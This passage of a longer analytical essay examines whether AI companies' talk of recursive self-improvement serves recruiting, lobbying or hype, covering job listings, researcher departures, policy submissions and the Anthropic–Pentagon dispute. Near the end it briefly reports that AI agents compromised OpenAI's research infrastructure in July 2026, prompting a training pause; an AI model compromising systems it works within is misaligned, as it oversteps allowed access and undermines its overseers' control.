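Meta had already hired many of its best-known recruits by 30 July, when Zuckerberg's letter said that the company's AI systems were improving themselves. The claim might have reassured researchers who thought Meta was behind, but the letter included no measurements, so it gave experts little reason to change their minds.

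OpenAI had a stronger recruiting motive that summer because it was losing staff. Altman told its researchers in an internal message around the start of July that "missionaries will beat mercenaries." TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* reported that he also wrote that OpenAI was reassessing pay for the whole organisation, so he evidently didn't expect the mission to be enough. Still, a company that can't or won't match the highest bid needs something else to offer, and a plan to automate AI research by a set date would appeal to many of the people Meta was trying to hire.

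The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* in June, the same month he publicly complained about Meta's offers, and OpenAI announced its research targets in October. OpenAI had also used the goal of building an automated researcher to attract applicants in 2023, but Meta's campaign made losing them much more damaging. Competition for researchers fits the timing of the mid-2025 change better than the desire for capital, which was already strong two years earlier. However, none of this shows that Altman had recruits in mind when he wrote a general essay for his blog.

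### Vacancies that name the goal

By 2026, developers were mentioning RSI in their job advertisements. According to OpenAI's listing *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, the company's RSI team aims to build systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct high-quality research at OpenAI". Recruits will design tests of research judgment and train models "to develop missing capabilities". The base salary is $295,000 to $445,000, plus equity.

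This wording is more careful than most of what OpenAI's leaders have told the public. "Ultimately" puts autonomous research in the future, and the duties include fixing the weakness in judgment that outside testers have found. One would expect such care from a company writing for experts who will soon see the work for themselves. A job posting is also harder to fake than an essay, because the company has to pay the person it hires and give them work.

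Anthropic recruits in similar terms. Its Discovery Team has the "north star goal of building an AI scientist", according to the job listing *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*. An advertisement for its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, describes the team's focus in 2026 as safety with "self-improving, highly autonomous AI systems".

OpenAI also uses the term to attract people who are worried about RSI. In March 2026, it advertised for a *Researcher, Loss of Control*. What appears to be the same post is now titled *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* and calls for people "passionate about mitigating the risks". A job board run by the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to choose careers by how much good they can do, lists OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness* under "direct high impact on an important cause".

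These vacancies help explain the warnings, which the desire for capital does not explain well. To hire safety researchers, a company has to convince them that it takes the danger seriously and that they could reduce it by working there.

News of a prominent hire can advertise a company's RSI work to other researchers, as a vacancy does. In July 2026, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, and within about a day OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining it to work on RSI, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*.

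### Researchers who left to work on RSI

Researchers who want to work on RSI can also join or found start-ups dedicated to it. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) describes Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders came from Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Salesforce. The company had fewer than 30 employees and no product in May 2026. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI and founded Core Automation, which he wants to make "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues left to found Discovery Loop, which aims to accelerate and eventually automate machine-learning research.

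Mirendil's founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, are the most informative case because they had worked on automated research at Anthropic, which they joined in late 2024 and left in December 2025. The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Mehta had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research, at times working alone. Mirendil plans to sell a system that designs experiments, evaluates models and runs the next round of training. Mehta knew how well Anthropic's version worked and still chose to start a company based on the idea.

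Their departure also counts against the claim that Anthropic will pull permanently ahead of other developers, since anyone who expected that would have had a strong reason to stay. Neyshabur and Mehta seem to believe that AI can do much of the work of AI research, but not that the current leaders can no longer be caught. Their choice may not reflect only their beliefs, however, because founding a company can pay very well even if the technology disappoints.

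Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive and one of the scientists behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, has published his reasons. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the question many times and gives three arguments:

- Superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, and he thinks these benefits outweigh the risks.
- Humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so he can do most good by helping to make it safe.
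- Self-improving methods can themselves make AI safer, for example by automatically searching models for unexpected abilities and failures.

The third argument has some support, since Clune and his colleagues have built such tools, including one that automatically finds unexpected capabilities in a model. The second is weaker than it sounds. One researcher's refusal may change nothing, but if every researcher reasons this way, their combined work may bring about the technology. The argument also suits an employer, because it implies that joining is the responsible choice for worried researchers. Clune makes this explicit when he writes that he wants the best minds on the problem, "especially those who care about AI safety".

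There are good reasons to think Clune is sincere. He published a paper on AI that generates better AI in 2019, long before anyone would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for the idea. His forecast is also modest for someone selling it. In July 2026, he told Schlak that he saw a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five. Linear interpolation between those figures gives about 15% by the end of 2028. That is a quarter of the chance that Anthropic's Jack Clark gave for full RSI, though the two may have meant slightly different things.

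### How hiring selects believers

If a company attracts expert employees by saying that RSI is near, many of them will have believed it before they saw any inside evidence. Even if hundreds of them agree with the company, their agreement is then weaker independent confirmation than it appears.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect RSI soon, and that 20% of them and 5% of the other 800 join a company that advertises it. The company gains 40 researchers from each group. Half of its new staff expect RSI soon, compared with a fifth of all researchers, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

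In general, if a share q of researchers are believers and each is k times as likely to join, their share of the new staff is

kq / (kq + 1 − q).

Departures can increase the share further. If 80% of the believers but only 40% of the others stay for two years, 32 believers and 16 others remain, and two thirds of that group expect RSI. A visitor would find that the longest-serving staff were the most convinced and might conclude that inside knowledge had convinced them. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has described a similar pattern in fear of AI, saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people do see more, but the same pattern would appear if unconcerned employees had been less likely to stay.

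The start-ups raise the same problem. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) called the upheaval at Google, including Dean's departure, the "clearest institutional evidence yet" that leading researchers see something extraordinary coming. But people who found a company devoted to RSI already expect it, and many of them trained in the same few laboratories. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, an article about one such company by an investor in it, says the eight founders share "a long-standing intellectual lineage", which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among eight strangers.

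Believers can be right even if they were selected for their beliefs, just as physicists who expect a particle to exist are more likely to join the search for it and sometimes find it. But outsiders should give more weight to people who changed their minds after joining. A developer could measure the selection by asking new staff when they expect RSI, asking them again a year later, and tracking who left. Just before he started at OpenAI, Zitong Yang doubted that AI could improve itself without people, so the selection is incomplete. If he came to expect RSI soon, his view would be better evidence than that of a colleague who already expected it when they joined.

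### Researchers whom the message repels

Advertising RSI can also drive away researchers who think it reckless. Jacob Coxon, the best-known example, left the industry in September 2026. He had earlier moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions.

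Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up equity that would have vested two months later. He wrote that AI developers' belief that their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade "is not a marketing stunt." Someone who had found Anthropic's claims empty from the inside would not have left for this reason. His testimony is stronger than that of an employee with Anthropic shares, though he still owned equity in OpenAI and had presumably taken the danger seriously before he joined.

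Far more researchers seem to share the worry but stay. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The number later passed 1,300. About a quarter of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026). This suggests that some felt uneasy about objecting in public. But the signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown, and they included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Shengjia Zhao, by then Meta's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

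Anthropic warns about RSI more than its rivals do, and Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi reported that it had lost relatively few researchers to start-ups, while many had left OpenAI, Google and Meta. In July 2026, Google, the most reticent of the three leading developers about RSI, lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

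Money could explain much of this. Axios reported that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public, and that Amodei worried about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Talk of RSI may also have made researchers care more about pay. Some fear that AI will soon do their work and end their bargaining power, which gives them a good reason to take the largest offer now.

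The message would have to put off many potential recruits to do a company more harm than good. In the earlier example, suppose that 5% of both groups would have joined without any advertising, giving the company 10 believers and 40 others. If advertising raises the believers' rate to 20%, the company gains 30 more believers. The advertising would have to put off 30 of the 40 others to cancel that gain.

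Outsiders can't tell how many researchers are put off by the advertising of recursive self-improvement (RSI), because people who decide not to apply rarely say so publicly. The increase in pay for OpenAI's RSI safety post is a small hint. In July, Schlak gave the range as $295,000 to $445,000, the same as for engineers on the RSI team. OpenAI now offers $380,000 to $500,000. Worried researchers may have become harder to hire, or OpenAI may want more of them.

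## Positioning for government favour

Governments can approve power lines, forbid the sale of chips to China and override state laws, none of which investors or researchers can do. Recursive self-improvement gives AI developers a reason to ask for all three. If the first country to automate AI research gains a lasting lead, other countries could stay weaker in science, industry and war, so a government should go to great lengths to come first.

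Developers can draw three demands from this, each of which would be worth a lot to them:

- The state should help supply power and chips. A developer would get faster permits, cheaper loans and perhaps a guaranteed buyer for its computing capacity.
- The state should restrain foreign rivals. Export controls would keep advanced chips from Chinese laboratories, and bans on Chinese models would leave more customers for American ones.
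- The state should avoid burdening domestic firms. A developer would have fewer rules to follow and fewer lawsuits to fear.

The argument depends on the lead lasting, but a country's lead is no more secure than a company's. It could shrink if the feedback is weak or a rival steals the leader's models. Even if the argument is right, the US government needs only one American company to win. Equal help for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would give none of them an edge over the other two.

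An official who accepts the argument may also conclude that the state should control such an important technology itself, a view that developers dislike.

### What developers asked for

In February 2025, the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March, and Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied a week later. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI made new proposals in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned.

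| Document | Money, power and contracts | Lighter rules | Restraints on rivals | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027; AI tools throughout the federal government | Faster permits for power and data centres | Tighter controls on chips and some model weights | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or 2027, and competition with China |
| Lehane, March 2025 | Tax credits, loans and guaranteed purchases of computing; faster federal contracts | Relief from state AI laws; liability protection; freedom to train on copyrighted work | Export controls on China; an international ban on Huawei chips | Competition with China |
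| OpenAI, June 2026 | Public investment in computing and energy | One federal law in place of state laws on the same risks | Stronger export controls; no unevaluated frontier models in federal agencies | RSI and other severe risks |
| Lehane, September 2026 | No specific request | Exemption for start-ups and other small developers | No specific request | AI that speeds up AI research |

Neither company mentioned automated AI research in March 2025. Anthropic came closer by defining powerful AI as a system that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, including computer science, and work alone for days or weeks. Such a system could presumably do AI research. Lehane wrote that the time needed to improve a model "keeps decreasing", but his evidence was how quickly computers now catch up with people on new tests, and he did not suggest that AI was doing the improving.

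Both companies had listed automated AI research as a danger in their safety policies since 2023, so they could have made the argument. But both left it out when they had a formal chance to ask the government for power, contracts and protection.

The simplest explanation is that the companies used the argument their audience already accepted. The administration's stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI, and both submissions discussed R1, a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Talk of RSI might have sounded like science fiction or a reason to regulate. The submissions are therefore good evidence that developers wanted the government's help, but poor evidence that they advertised RSI to get it. Altman told the public about "larval" self-improvement three months later. The companies may also have discussed RSI with officials in private, which written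 submissions wouldn't show.

OpenAI's Lehane asked the government to help pay for data centres, or at least to reassure lenders by promising to buy computing capacity. Anthropic concentrated instead on permits and power lines, though it suggested using some existing federal funds. Its target of 50 gigawatts, if all used for computing, would cost about $2.3 trillion at the cost per gigawatt implied by Altman's plans of October 2025.

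Their requests on chip controls conflicted. Lehane wanted to put more countries in the least restricted group and remove limits on how much computing power each could buy. Anthropic wanted the government to consider lowering the number of advanced chips that a country in the middle group could order without review, which was then 1,700 per order, or about $40 million worth. Anthropic buys computing power and doesn't sell chips, so tighter controls would cost it far less than they would cost Nvidia. They might even leave more chips for American buyers.

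Anthropic also favoured a rule that would bind the company. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI posed critical risks to national security, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems".

### A constant request with a new reason

OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in both 2025 and 2026, but gave different reasons. In March 2025, Lehane complained that state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year and warned that such a patchwork would weaken America against China. He proposed that companies voluntarily work with federal testers in exchange for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) noted that the relief would cover companies "big and small", so start-ups would receive it too.

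By June 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress to override state laws on frontier safety as part of a plan for managing recursive self-improvement (RSI). It reported "early signs" of RSI "in today's systems" and called it potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. Under the plan, companies would have to publish how they track their progress towards RSI and share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Outside assessors would periodically check those measurements.

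In its policy papers, OpenAI kept the same request but changed its reason, so one may suspect that it chose the reason to suit the request. This is the best evidence in those papers that OpenAI advertised recursive self-improvement to win government favour. But OpenAI was also offering much more in return. In 2025 it had proposed voluntary cooperation. In 2026 it proposed mandatory testing before release, annual audits and penalties for companies that broke the rules, and it opposed blanket protection from liability.

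OpenAI may have offered more because it had come to take RSI more seriously. It also had less bargaining power, because California, New York and Illinois had by then produced their own frontier safety measures. A single federal law modelled on those measures, even a strict one, might burden OpenAI less than a growing number of state laws.

The details are consistent with either reading. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block its release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the plan, pointed out that the plan's obligations look like a list but form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For example, if Congress overrode the state laws at once and CAISI then needed three years to hire enough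 experts, OpenAI would be free of the state laws three years before it faced the full federal requirements. OpenAI wrote that Congress should override state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". That would prevent the gap only if "in place" means working, not merely enacted.

Public tracking of RSI would affect developers unevenly too. A company that was ahead would get official confirmation of its lead, which would interest investors and recruits, but it would also show rivals what was possible. Companies that were behind would have to reveal it. In its September progress report, OpenAI said that the law should require such tracking and that it would keep publishing its progress even if the law didn't. OpenAI was already publishing figures, so the promise required little change at the time, but keeping it could hurt the company if progress stalled.

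OpenAI also used the term RSI in two senses. In June it described RSI as AI development "itself accelerated by AI", which was broad enough to cover what its researchers were already doing. In September, Lehane wrote about agents completing research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and added, "This is not recursive self-improvement". He wrote that OpenAI should not pursue the fully autonomous kind until it could do so safely. Three days earlier, Pachocki had written that OpenAI was focusing its research towards RSI. The broad definition made RSI sound close enough to justify a stronger federal institution, while the narrow one was more reassuring. OpenAI may have chosen each definition for its effect, or different people may have written the two texts without agreeing on what RSI meant.

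In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI published its June plan right after a new executive order on AI, and he considered the timing excellent. He chose to read the passage on RSI favourably, but admitted that it was "not exactly leveling with you" about the full scope of the problem. If he is right, OpenAI was understating the danger in what it told policymakers. That is more consistent with a company that wants light rules than with one trying to frighten officials into protecting it.

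OpenAI had also mentioned RSI to policymakers as a reason for restraint. Its earlier statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, said that safety research could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as RSI came closer. Lehane returned to the idea in September, calling for shared standards on when to slow or stop. A company that wanted only subsidies and light rules would be taking a needless risk by suggesting a slowdown to officials.

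### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In his October 2025 essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks shared Clark's post on 14 October and accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Pietsch reported that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

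Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei rejected the accusation a week later and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and that the technology investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. A company would stress its agreement with the White House whether it really agreed or only wanted favours, so these replies don't show which was true of Anthropic.

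Anthropic did want some rules, as its own submission shows. Whether those rules would hurt start-ups, as Sacks claimed, depends on whom they cover. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with sales of $5 billion and 10% at one with $100 million, so a rule for every company would favour the larger one. A rule that covered only the few developers of the most capable models would spare the start-up entirely. It would also do little to help Anthropic against Google, which can afford compliance more easily than Anthropic can.

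A better version of the charge is that Anthropic wanted the law to require what it was already doing. It would then pay almost nothing extra, while less careful rivals would have to hire testers and write policies. But Anthropic's main competitors had already published their own safety policies, so requiring one would have given Anthropic only a small advantage, though a stricter rule might have given it a larger one.

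Sacks's third claim was that Anthropic spread fear in order to get those rules. Clark expressed fear in his essay, and Anthropic lobbied for rules, but someone who was sincerely afraid would also want rules. Telling sincere fear from a tactic would require seeing whether Anthropic still supported a safety measure that hurt it and helped its rivals.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, had his own reasons to make the charge. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) summarised his core claim, that safety talk was "a mere commercial tactic", and called it "a convenient line for the accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. If all warnings are sales tactics, officials who dislike regulation can ignore them. Sacks could still be right about Anthropic, and Clark could still be right about AI despite Anthropic's interest in regulation.

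### What the government granted and what it imposed

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan gave developers much of what they wanted. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, including faster permits for data centres and energy, wider federal use of AI and more safety testing. It regretted the lack of strict export controls and of transparency standards for developers. In a filing to the White House that October, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased that the plan recognised the importance of chips, data, talent and energy, and asked for more energy.

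It is hard to say how much of this the developers' lobbying achieved. Just Security reports that Google, the Business Roundtable and many other organisations also submitted proposals, and the administration had made energy a priority from its first day. Anthropic was disappointed on two requests, both of which would have restricted American companies. Either way, the government adopted many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's ideas even though their submissions had not mentioned automated AI research, so the two companies had little reason to think they needed to mention RSI to win this kind of help.

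Anthropic was also doing well as a government supplier. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists Anthropic's gains by autumn 2025. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In August, Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of government.

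The relationship broke down over two restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it gave way within three days. Amodei publicly refused two days later. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers it suspects might spy or commit sabotage.

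The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the annualised revenue that Anthropic reported that month. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because of the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, the California court found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's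 design". Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

Amodei knew what Anthropic stood to lose when he refused, so his refusal is good evidence that the company meant what it said about weapons and surveillance, and that it would not do just anything for a government contract. But it reveals little about whether Anthropic believed its statements on RSI, because the two sides were not arguing about RSI. The appeals court had already identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, in an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

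On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but this order was not about RSI either. Chow (2026) reported, in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had seen only a narrow method, which had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It surprised analysts and technology experts, according to Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*. The department lifted the order after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

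Still, the order shows how the national-security argument can work against the company that makes it. If a developer tells officials that its models will decide the balance of power, they are likely to take an interest in who uses those models. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset" and to restrict exports of some models. Fifteen months later, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's own products, a step that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called an escalation.

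On the day the order forced it to switch off its two newest models, Anthropic repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a fair process set out in law. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had proposed that CAISI should not have that power. Anthropic's position could harm Anthropic considerably, which makes it harder to dismiss as a bid for light rules. But the company also stood to benefit, because a process based on technical facts would have protected it from an order like the one it had just received.

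### Did the strategy fail, or was there no strategy?

The penalties are weak evidence about what Anthropic wanted beforehand, because a company can want the government's favour and fail to get it. Anthropic's actions after it learned that its message was unwelcome are better evidence.

Anthropic had learned this by October 2025 at the latest, when Sacks attacked it, but it kept talking about the dangers of RSI. Clark published his forecast the following May, and *When AI builds itself* followed in June, while the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Anthropic knew the political risk, because it warned investors of a backlash in its S-1. Suppose a company trying to please the White House would have continued like this 20% of the time, and a company with other reasons to speak 80% of the time. Anthropic's persistence would then divide the odds that it was trying to please the White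 House by four. That counts heavily against the idea that it warned about RSI to win federal contracts or light rules from this administration.

It counts much less against the idea that Anthropic wanted protection from rivals, because the White House is not the only source of rules. State legislatures were writing their own, and by September 2026 Congress was considering several proposals on frontier safety. A company could offend one administration and still expect to gain from a law that outlasted it. Sacks himself complained that Anthropic was having too much success in the states.

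OpenAI's conduct fits the government explanation better, at least in 2026. It made RSI central to its requests once officials were working on frontier safety, and it was still seeking the relief from state laws that it had wanted since 2025. But Altman had begun advertising RSI to the public a year before OpenAI made it central to its requests. A wish for government favour can help explain why OpenAI kept talking about RSI and what it chose to emphasise, but not why it started.

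Congress could test OpenAI's motive by offering a bill that required developers to track RSI, as OpenAI asked, but didn't give it the relief it wanted from state laws. Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially raise" safety standards, even if it would have designed them differently. In the same article, he endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. But the state legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them.

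## The charge of hype

A company can advertise RSI to win money, recruits or a favourable law and still describe its progress accurately. Critics who call the claims hype also accuse the companies of claiming more than their evidence supports.

### Hype and its neighbours

Hype means claiming more than one's evidence supports in order to win attention, money or backing. It is easy to confuse with other failings. A chief executive might, for example, tell investors that "AI now does our research" when the company's AI agents finish 30% of the research tasks they get.

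If she knows this is false and wants investors to believe it, she is lying. If she has never looked at the 30% figure and cares only how the sentence sounds, it is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. If she knows the figure, sincerely thinks it understates what the agents can do, and would say the same to a friend with nothing to invest, she is honestly overconfident. US law also recognises puffery, which is exaggeration so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. "The smartest AI on Earth" would probably count as puffery, but "Our agents finish 90% of research tasks" would not, because a buyer could rely on it and lose money.

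Hype can involve lying, indifference to the truth or puffery, but a sincere believer can also hype by presenting thin evidence as strong. Critics therefore need to show that a claim went beyond the evidence and that the speaker made it to gain something, but not that the speaker lied. The first is usually easier to show because it doesn't require knowing what the speaker was thinking.

### Alarm as advertising

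Critics of a technology can advertise it without meaning to. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, wrote an essay about this, which Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discussed under the name "criti-hype". If a company boasts that its software can sway any voter, a critic who warns that the software will end democracy accepts the boast and disputes only whether the effect is good. People who hear both will think the software works, though neither has shown that it does.

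Vinsel's target was outside critics, but with RSI the developers raise the alarm themselves. In Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, an analyst called Anthropic's essay "potentially scary because it's also great marketing". A frightening claim can help sales, but that doesn't show it is false, and the claim still has to be tested to find out whether it is true.

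Vinsel also complains, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that critical scholars too often study hyped technologies that few people use yet and neglect the ones already doing harm. OpenAI included a present-day problem in its September progress report. In July 2026, the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. An outsider can take that incident seriously without accepting any forecast about RSI.

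### Which "self" improves?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected to how much the term RSI can cover. He argued in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic's figures on code showed only that "AI is a useful coding tool that humans can leverage". He called Anthropic's essay "a bait and switch" to some degree, because the company warned about losing control of AI but had shown only faster coding "entirely under human control". Noah Giansiracusa similarly told Scientific American that the code figures suggested a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl directed his remark about a "hype train" at the big AI companies in general.

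Anthropic reserved the term RSI for full RSI and wrote that it had not reached it, so Marcus's accusation does not quite fit. Marcus was the one who used the term to mean a coding tool. Anthropic based its warning on extending the trend in its code figures, a step that any reader could see and dispute. Marcus himself wrote that the progress was real and that the essay's argument for slowing down deserved consideration. His complaint fits OpenAI better, which has used RSI both for what its researchers do now and for something it says it has not begun.

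Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He draws on a technical paper's principle that every improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgment. For a coding agent, the signal might be a set of tests. There is no comparable signal for whether a research direction deserves a year of work, so the loop still depends on a person's judgment. When a company says that its AI is improving itself, outsiders can therefore ask which human judgment the company has automated and what has replaced it.

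Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which soon produces a howl. This comparison is weaker than his question, because an agent that trains a model and measures the result gains new information, whereas a microphone picks up only what the loudspeaker has just played. He makes a stronger point when he adds that agents with the same training tend to choose the same tasks. New measurements don't help much if every agent investigates the same thing.

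Defenders can reply that young sciences often use vague words honestly. Biologists spoke of genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of. According to an article from 4S, a society of scholars who study science and technology, buzzwords and hype are a lasting feature of science as well as marketing, but some cases call for precise definitions, such as the regulation of safety-critical equipment. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards RSI, and it would be hard to tell whether a company had complied until someone defined RSI. The reply therefore works for researchers still working out the concept, but not for a company that sets dates, declares milestones and proposes legislation.

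### Did OpenAI move its target?

OpenAI's research intern is a good test of the charge, because the company announced the goal just over ten months before it declared success. In the livestream of 28 October that introduced the goal (OpenAI, 2025), Altman said that the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded", and that it was more useful to aim for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and "define what that means". He and Pachocki described the intern that would come first only loosely.

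Pachocki gave some of the details the following spring, in an interview with MIT Technology Review (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*) and on a podcast (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). In another transcript of the podcast, from CEO Interviews, he distinguishes the intern from the researcher partly by how long each would work "mostly autonomously".

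| When | What the intern would do | How much people would do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, livestream | "Meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a lot of computing power | Not specified, though Altman called it an "assistant" |
| March 2026, MIT Technology Review | Take on tasks that would occupy a person for a few days | Set the goals; the intern would be "autonomous" |
| Spring 2026, podcast | Carry out specific technical ideas | Supply the ideas |
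| September 2026, progress report | Carry out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days | Direct the work |

OpenAI's target barely changed after October 2025, mainly because OpenAI had hardly defined it at the time. Pachocki had promised meaningful acceleration. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that its findings fitted an impression shared by many staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it did not say by how much. The definition it used that month was more precise than the original promise, though it omitted one condition, which concerned scale rather than ability. Altman had written in October 2025 that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

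The comparison with March 2026 is less favourable. Heaven quoted "an autonomous AI research intern" and explained that the system would handle a small number of specific problems "by itself". Six months later, OpenAI's intern worked under human direction and often needed a person to step in. However, Pachocki had publicly narrowed the goal well before the deadline. He told the podcast that he did not expect a system that year that could simply be told to improve a model or solve alignment. If OpenAI lowered its ambitions, it did so months before it saw the final results.

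A more serious weakness is that the definition includes no success rate. A system that completes 5% of several-day tasks and one that completes 90% both "can" carry them out. OpenAI broke down its agents' success by task length, but the text of its report gives no rate for tasks of several days. OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably excluded a lot of open-ended research, so the published rates may overstate the agents' abilities. Gear Live had good reason to point out that the company had evaluated its own work.

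The word "intern" also suggests more than the definition requires. A reporter for The Information took the October target to mean AI that could do research "on the level of a research intern". A human intern at an AI laboratory typically spends about three months on a project and hopes to produce a paper. OpenAI's system can do some of the tasks an intern does in a week, which is useful but different from completing such a project. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* described it more exactly as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers".

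OpenAI has softened its 2028 target more than its target for the intern. Pachocki himself spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher" in the livestream, so the stronger wording was not just The Decoder's paraphrase, and OpenAI changed its own language when it later mentioned human supervision. Pachocki had already told Heaven in March that people would stay "in charge and setting the goals", so the change was not sudden.

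### Agents on unpublished research questions

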